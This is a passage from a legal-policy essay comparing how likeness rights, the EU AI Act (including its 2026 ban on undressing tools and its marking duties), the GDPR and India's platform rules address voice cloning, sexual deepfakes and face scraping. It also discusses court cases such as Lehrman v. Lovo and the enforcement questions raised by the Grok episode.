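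A Berlin court applied such rules to a cloned voice in August 2025. Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, had sued a YouTuber for using an AI voice that sounded like his in two videos, which also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice lawfully from a software provider. The court held that this made no difference, because many listeners would take the voice for Lehmann's and Lehmann had not agreed to its use. It treated the AI clone like an imitation by a human impressionist and awarded Lehmann €4,000, its estimate of what a licence for the two videos would have cost.

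The defence failed because the court did not need to know what the provider had trained on, or even who the provider was. For the same reason, a likeness right is useful against zero-shot imitation.

### Tennessee, the NO FAKES bill and two voice actors

Tennessee, the home of the country music industry, passed the first American state law aimed at AI voice cloning in March 2024. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect that July. It defines a voice to include simulations that people can readily identify with a particular individual. It also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is producing people's likenesses or voices without permission.

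That provision fits the person-specific models on sharing sites well. If somebody fine-tuned an image generator on photographs of the teacher and offered the file for download in Tennessee, she could object before anyone had used it. A general speech generator that can copy any voice would be harder to challenge, since its developer will point to uses such as audiobooks, dubbing and helping people who have lost their speech.

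The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right throughout the United States. Republican and Democratic senators reintroduced it in April 2025, but neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint, and an individual who published one could owe $5,000 for each work that contained it. The bill also limits how long a licence can last, so a young actor could not sign away the rights to a digital double for life.

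In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two New York voice actors, Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued a voice-cloning company under older laws. Both had recorded scripts for anonymous customers on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. One customer told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research, and Sage understood that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage earned $400. Later they heard a podcast about AI and the Hollywood strikes in which a chatbot spoke in Lehrman's voice. They allege that the customers worked for Lovo, which sold clones of both actors' voices under invented names.

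In July 2025 a federal judge decided which claims could continue:

- The claim under New York's civil rights law, which bars the use of a person's voice in advertising or trade without written consent, survived. The judge accepted that it can cover a digital clone.
- The claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection laws also survived.
- The federal trade mark claims failed.
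- Copyright protected Sage's actual recordings, so that part of her claim survived. It did not protect either actor against new speech that merely sounds like them.
- The claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright failed, because the complaint did not explain adequately how it did. The judge allowed the actors to try again.

So one claim did concern training, but it was a copyright claim. The likeness claim that survived concerned the clones Lovo sold.

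### Whether the right serves only the famous

Critics can cite the Indian orders as evidence that these rights protect celebrities. The Devgn and Khushi Kapoor orders describe the claimants' films, awards, endorsements and followers at length, and the shorter Bachchan orders also stress the claimants' fame. In Devgn's case, the judge inferred his personality rights from his celebrity status. A teacher in Pune has no endorsements to lose and probably cannot afford a commercial suit in the Delhi High Court.

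But people who are not famous have the right too. Lehrman and Sage were little-known working actors, and the New York statute protects any living person. The Danish draft and the Tennessee act also cover everyone. For the worst material, ordinary people in India have a cheaper remedy than a lawsuit. The judge in Devgn's case pointed out that he could have reported the obscene pictures to the platforms, whose grievance officers must act within 24 hours. She warned that future claimants who skip this step may not get an urgent order.

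The cost of suing is a more serious problem than the legal definition. Lehmann, a professional with a recognisable voice, won €4,000. Someone whose voice has no market rate could expect less, and would have to find the right person and sue them. A complaint to a data protection authority is free, and the authority investigates. Fixed damages such as those in the NO FAKES bill would help, but only if she could identify the defendant.

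### Parody and reporting

A right to stop imitations can also silence satirists and journalists. Indian judges have recognized this from the start. The court in the Mehndi case warned that too much emphasis on publicity rights could chill free speech, and the Anil Kapoor ruling says that the law protects news, satire and genuine criticism. But the same ruling says that speech becomes illegal when it tarnishes or blackens someone's personality, and much satire is meant to do that.

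One part of the Khushi Kapoor order concerns real photographs. Living Media India, a publishing company, runs an archive that licenses pictures of public figures, including some of Kapoor at premieres and fashion shows. The judge found that selling these licences without Kapoor's consent exploited her likeness and violated copyright, and gave the company 36 hours to remove 91 listed web addresses. The order lists no lawyer for the company. Newspapers and magazines depend on such archives, and the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer. If the reasoning survives a full hearing, an actress could control who supplies the press with ordinary pictures of her public appearances.

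Politicians can use the right too. Mahajani (2026), in *Bombay HC Adjourns Nitin Gadkari’s Plea Seeking Removal Of Alleged Deepfake Content*, reports that Gadkari, a government minister, sued Meta, X, Google and unknown persons. The dispute involves ethanol-blended fuel, which he has promoted. A fake speech could seriously mislead motorists, but mocking a minister over his fuel policy is political speech, and the suit could cover both.

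Other judges have been more careful. In Devgn's case, the judge refused to order the removal of a fan page's images, which were neither commercial nor obscene, until the page's owner had a chance to respond. By October 2026, the courts were taking a narrower approach to celebrities' claims, according to Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026).

Much of the danger therefore comes from the procedure. An exception for satire does little good if the satirist is absent when the judge decides and the platform has no reason to defend him. Urgent orders without a hearing seem justified for sexual deepfakes, where delay causes most of the harm and there is little legitimate speech to lose. Giving the uploader a few days' notice in other cases would remove much of the objection, but not all of it, because a convincing parody can deceive people, as the Italian dispute over Enrico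 Mentana's cloned voice showed.

### Whether any of these rights reaches training

No court or statute described here has yet used a likeness right to stop a company from training on someone's face or voice. The teacher's right over her likeness begins to matter when the model generates speech that imitates her, because copying her interview into a dataset and adjusting a model's weights produce nothing that anyone could see or hear as an imitation.

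Rights over one's face and voice come closest to data protection law when they impose liability for tools. The Arijit Singh ruling, the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill all cover technology before a particular fake appears. But a tool is unlawful because of the imitation it offers, so a company that trained a model on a million scraped voices to transcribe speech would not be liable, while one that built a clone of a singer from a single lawfully bought album would be.

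The Bachchans' request would extend the right to the period before anyone has used the new model to imitate someone. If a court granted it, Google would presumably have to keep deepfakes of the couple out of the material it shares. Genuine footage of them would be unaffected. Contracts currently give performers better control over training on genuine recordings. Lehrman and Sage say they were told what their recordings were for, and they can sue over the broken promise. The teacher had no agreement with the company that scraped her interview, so she has to rely on data protection law to challenge the training itself.

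## Laws aimed at what a system does

A likeness right lets someone object to an imitation of herself, but some newer laws directly regulate what a system does or the kind of output it produces, so an authority can act even if nobody in the pictures has complained. The EU's 2024 AI Act includes such rules, as do India's rules for online platforms.

### Scraping faces for recognition databases

One of the AI Act's bans covers both how a system collects data and what it builds. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that creates or expands a face recognition database by scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV without targeting particular people. Clearview's database is the obvious example. BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* lists this practice alongside social scoring.

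The ban mostly does not apply to developers of image generators. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude scraping faces to build models that draw fictitious people, because those models do not recognise anyone. The guidelines also exclude voice recordings. But they treat a database as covered if someone could use it for face recognition, even if it also has other purposes. A developer that computes embeddings to group the pictures of each person could therefore come close to breaking the ban. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, so the final interpretation rests with the Court of Justice.

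### The ban on undressing tools

A ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, and Parliament included its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

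The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds Article 5(1)(ba) to the AI Act. The article covers any AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". Nobody may sell, launch or use such a system without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations.

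The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and offers it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system professionally. The ban treats them differently:

- A provider breaks it if generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- A provider also breaks it if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
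- A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

A provider does not break the ban merely because its system has a capability the ban mentions. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images, video or audio. A provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard is clearer than the Canadian commissioner's demand for "sufficient" safeguards at xAI, since it allows for the possibility that some attempts succeed. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Most of these work after the developer has collected its data.

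The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts or sexual activity are visible. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis or other minimal clothing, so the ban would probably not have covered them. The ban includes audio, so it does cover a fake sexual recording in the music teacher's voice.

The ban's effect on models that anyone can download is less clear. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not from its bans. A general image generator may refuse to undress people until someone spends 15 minutes fine-tuning it on a home computer. The original developer is not responsible for the result if the fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification, but the amendment does not define that term. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar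 sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

A man who uses AI to make nude pictures of a teacher on his own computer is not a deployer under the AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. The GDPR has a similar gap. Criminal law may fill part of it, since a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, publishing sexual deepfakes without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm.

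### Marking generated pictures and sound

The duty to mark AI-generated content covers far more material but requires much less. Since 2 August 2026, AI-generated or altered content has had to carry marks that software can detect, and deepfakes have needed a label for viewers or listeners, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers add the marks and deployers tell people about deepfakes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

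Marking does not reduce what a model can do. A voice generator can still copy the teacher's voice, and a labelled nude picture can still humiliate her. A machine-readable mark helps only if the website or phone that receives the file checks for it, and people who run a downloaded model can often remove the step that adds the mark. The duty to mark is more useful against deception, for example when a broadcaster makes a newsreader appear to say words he never said.

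Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to mark content, and €35 million or 7% for the more serious offence of breaking the undressing ban, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

### India's rules on synthetic content

India's government has regulated the output of generative models through platforms. The IT ministry amended its platform rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. It acted under the Information Technology Act of 2000, not data protection law, according to Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

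The rules define synthetically generated information as audio or visual material that is created or altered by computer so that it appears authentic, and that depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to see as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event" (quoted in Fox Mandal, 2026). The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility work and good-faith educational or design work (LexisNexis, 2026).

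India's IT rules bind intermediaries, which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) describes as those who receive, store or send information for someone else. Companies that offer tools for creating synthetic content must label it prominently and remove it if it is misused, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). The rules also require information about where synthetic material came from, and intermediaries must look for prohibited content without waiting for a report (Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026)). They have three hours to obey a government or court order, down from 36.

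A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its immunity for what users post. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* (2026) links this immunity, which comes from section 79 of the Information Technology Act, to compliance. Losing it is a serious threat to a social network but a weaker one to an undressing service, which makes the picture itself and may never have had immunity.

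The teacher in Pune would still benefit from the rules. They apply regardless of who published the original photograph, a question that matters a great deal under the DPDP Act, and she does not have to wait until 2027. But the three-hour deadline leaves platforms so little time to tell a deepfake from a joke that they have good reason to remove both.

### Five questions about each law

| Law | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What an authority must prove | Who can complain | What it can order |
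|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processing of personal data | Controllers and processors, except individuals acting privately | That processing took place; the controller must then show that it complied | The person concerned, or an organisation acting for her | An end to processing, erasure, fines |
| AI Act: face scraping | Untargeted scraping to build a recognition database | Sellers and professional users of the scraping system | The method of scraping and the nature of the database | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Withdrawal of the system, fines |
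| AI Act: undressing tools | A system that generates intimate material | Providers and professional users | For providers, an intended purpose, or a foreseeable result and poor safeguards; for users, their purpose | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Safeguards, withdrawal of the system, fines |
| AI Act: marking | Generated or altered content | Providers and professional users | A missing mark or label | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Marks or labels, fines |
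| India's platform rules | Realistic synthetic audio or pictures | Platforms and generation services | Unlawful or unlabelled content and a failure to act on it | Users, through the platform's complaint officer | Removal; the platform may lose its immunity |

Under the AI Act, a journalist who tests an undressing app on her own photograph can complain before the app has harmed anyone. Under the GDPR, a complainant needs to show that the company processed data about her. She can, however, go to court if the authority ignores her complaint for three months, a right the AI Act does not provide.

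The AI Act also divides enforcement between the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and for systems integrated into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to qualify on both grounds. National authorities handle most other systems. They can ask the AI Office to look into a case that falls under the office's responsibility, and it has up to four months to say whether it will act. In June, a national regulator said that the EU had not fully settled how to divide the work, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* (2026).

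### A cloned voice and a malicious program

If someone clones the teacher's voice from her radio interview and phones her mother to ask for money, data protection law applies because the recording and the fake speech both relate to the teacher. She can complain if the service cannot justify using her voice. The other laws in the table help her less. The undressing ban does not apply because the call is not sexual. The service has to mark the audio, but her mother's phone probably won't check for marks. India's rules cover realistic audio, but their removal duties help little if the caller never posts the recording.

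Suppose someone asks a language model to write a program that encrypts a hospital's files so that he can demand a ransom. Neither the request nor the program needs to mention a living person, and the model doesn't need data about the hospital's patients to write the program. The model probably learned to program from public code, which contains some names and email addresses in comments, but it would program just as well if a developer removed them all.

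Data protection law applies to such an attack mainly through its consequences. If the program reaches patient records, the GDPR requires the hospital to have protected them properly and to report the breach, and the attacker is processing the patients' data unlawfully. The company that offers the model could comply fully with the GDPR even if the model writes the program. If a developer relies on legitimate interest to train on the names in the code, an authority might count the model's dangerous uses against it. That argument would be weak, because the attack doesn't harm the programmers whose names appear in the comments, and the developer could avoid the argument by deleting the names.

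The AI Act has rules that fit this capability better. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks, test the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*). None of these duties depends on personal data. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers lists offensive hacking among the risks they should assess.

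Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even though smaller models can also be dangerous. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which partly answers the objection. But a small model fine-tuned for hacking could still fall outside these duties.

### Limiting the purposes of a trained model

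Some lawyers want to extend the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation to the models themselves. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process the data further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The principle does not apply to anonymous data. Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, so its owner could sell it for a purpose that the people in the training data would have rejected.

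Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of a hospital research group that trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from patients' voices. The patients agreed because they wanted to improve treatment. If the group anonymises the model, it can sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on recordings of people who call its hotline. No restriction would apply to the sale. The GDPR would apply when the insurer analysed a caller, but callers might have to consent or go without insurance.

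One proposal would let companies train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to trace its original purpose. Developers would also have to consider harmful uses they do not intend. If they found high-risk ones, they would have to register the model with an authority, which could refuse permission to publish the weights and instead require the developer to offer access through its own servers, so that someone remained responsible for who used the model and why.

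The proposal goes further than the GDPR because it protects people who were never in the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a trained model gives its owner power over anyone whose data it could analyse, even before the owner uses it. A voice generator gives its owner similar power over anyone whose voice has been recorded and put online.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop a company from training on her interview, since the radio station did not record it to build voice generators. It would restrict a company that paid actors to record speech "for general voice generation" much less, because copying a stranger's voice would arguably fit that purpose. Using the model for fraud would violate its stated purpose, but fraud is already illegal.

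For malicious code, the registration scheme matters more than the purpose of the data. Programmers often publish code for anyone to reuse, so a rule that traced its purpose would restrict little. An authority that could refuse publication of a model's weights would have real control over who could use the model to write malware. But such a licensing system has little to do with personal data and could exist without any rule about the purpose of a dataset.

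A more serious objection is that a strict rule could also block harmless uses. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that companies rarely collect customer data to train models, and often want to reuse what they have. A strict rule could also stop a researcher from using old radio interviews to help software understand regional accents. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) discusses another objection, that developers cannot identify every relevant purpose when they design a system. It favours asking people for consent when a new purpose arises, which works for a hospital with a list of patients but not for a company that scraped data about millions of strangers.

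Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would help research, because patients will donate data more willingly if they trust that nobody will sell the results to an insurer. That argument is persuasive for hospitals but has little force for scraped portraits and interviews, since nobody donated them.

### Whether data protection authorities should enforce these rules

Data protection authorities have a practical advantage over newer regulators because they already have staff, complaint forms and powers to inspect companies, stop processing and impose fines. Ruschemeier notes that they acted early on generative AI, with an EDPB task force on ChatGPT and proceedings in Italy. Both began more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Someone like the teacher may not know whether her complaint concerns data or the design of a product, so it would help her if one office dealt with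 both.

In 2024 the European Data Protection Board asked for its members to have a larger role under the AI Act. The Act's 2026 amendment lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documents from market surveillance authorities, and it leaves the GDPR in force. A data protection authority can therefore work on a case like Grok without becoming the AI Act's main enforcer.

These authorities are struggling with their existing work. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, who want more regulation, describe the GDPR's enforcement as grossly deficient and its purpose limitation rule as "rather toothless". Ireland's inquiry into Grok's images had produced no decision after more than nine months. To assess hacking tools as well, the authorities would need different expertise and probably a much larger budget.

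Data protection law is also an indirect way to control some capabilities. An authority worried about malicious code would have to base its case on names in the training data, and a court could fairly ask what those names had to do with the danger. With voice cloning, the personal data is directly connected to the danger, so the case for having data protection authorities regulate it is stronger. The undressing ban falls between these two examples, because each picture concerns an identifiable person but the main evidence is how the system behaves when tested.

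### Whether Grok showed a lack of rules or of enforcement

The politicians who added the undressing ban saw a gap in the law. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations for the European Parliament, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes (Euronews, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that more provisions are the best response. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and she argues that this duty covered Grok. She thinks X left out or removed safeguards for the sake of speed and market value.

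In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue for stronger rules. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in such material or associated with it. Manipulated images of only eight members, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that linked their portraits or biographies to undressing tools.

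Shultz and colleagues argue that EU law acts after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the pictures, and reserves its strictest duties for the largest platforms, although most of this material is on small sites. They add that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act set no fixed deadline for removal, while American and British rules now set a 48-hour limit. Their criticism of the GDPR is only partly fair, because the regulation's duty of data protection by design, which Italy relied on against ClothOff, applies before any harm occurs.

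For Grok, Vergnolle has the better argument. X and xAI are large, identifiable companies, and the law already required them to consider these risks before launching the image tools. But the new ban would make a similar case easier to prove. The AI Office could enter the requests itself, see whether the system produced intimate pictures and check the safeguards, without first deciding who controlled whose data. For the bikini pictures, it would probably still need the older laws.

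Bans, new or old, have little effect on small offshore services that ignore them. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The payment companies' pressure on Civitai suggests that this can work, at least for one site at a time.
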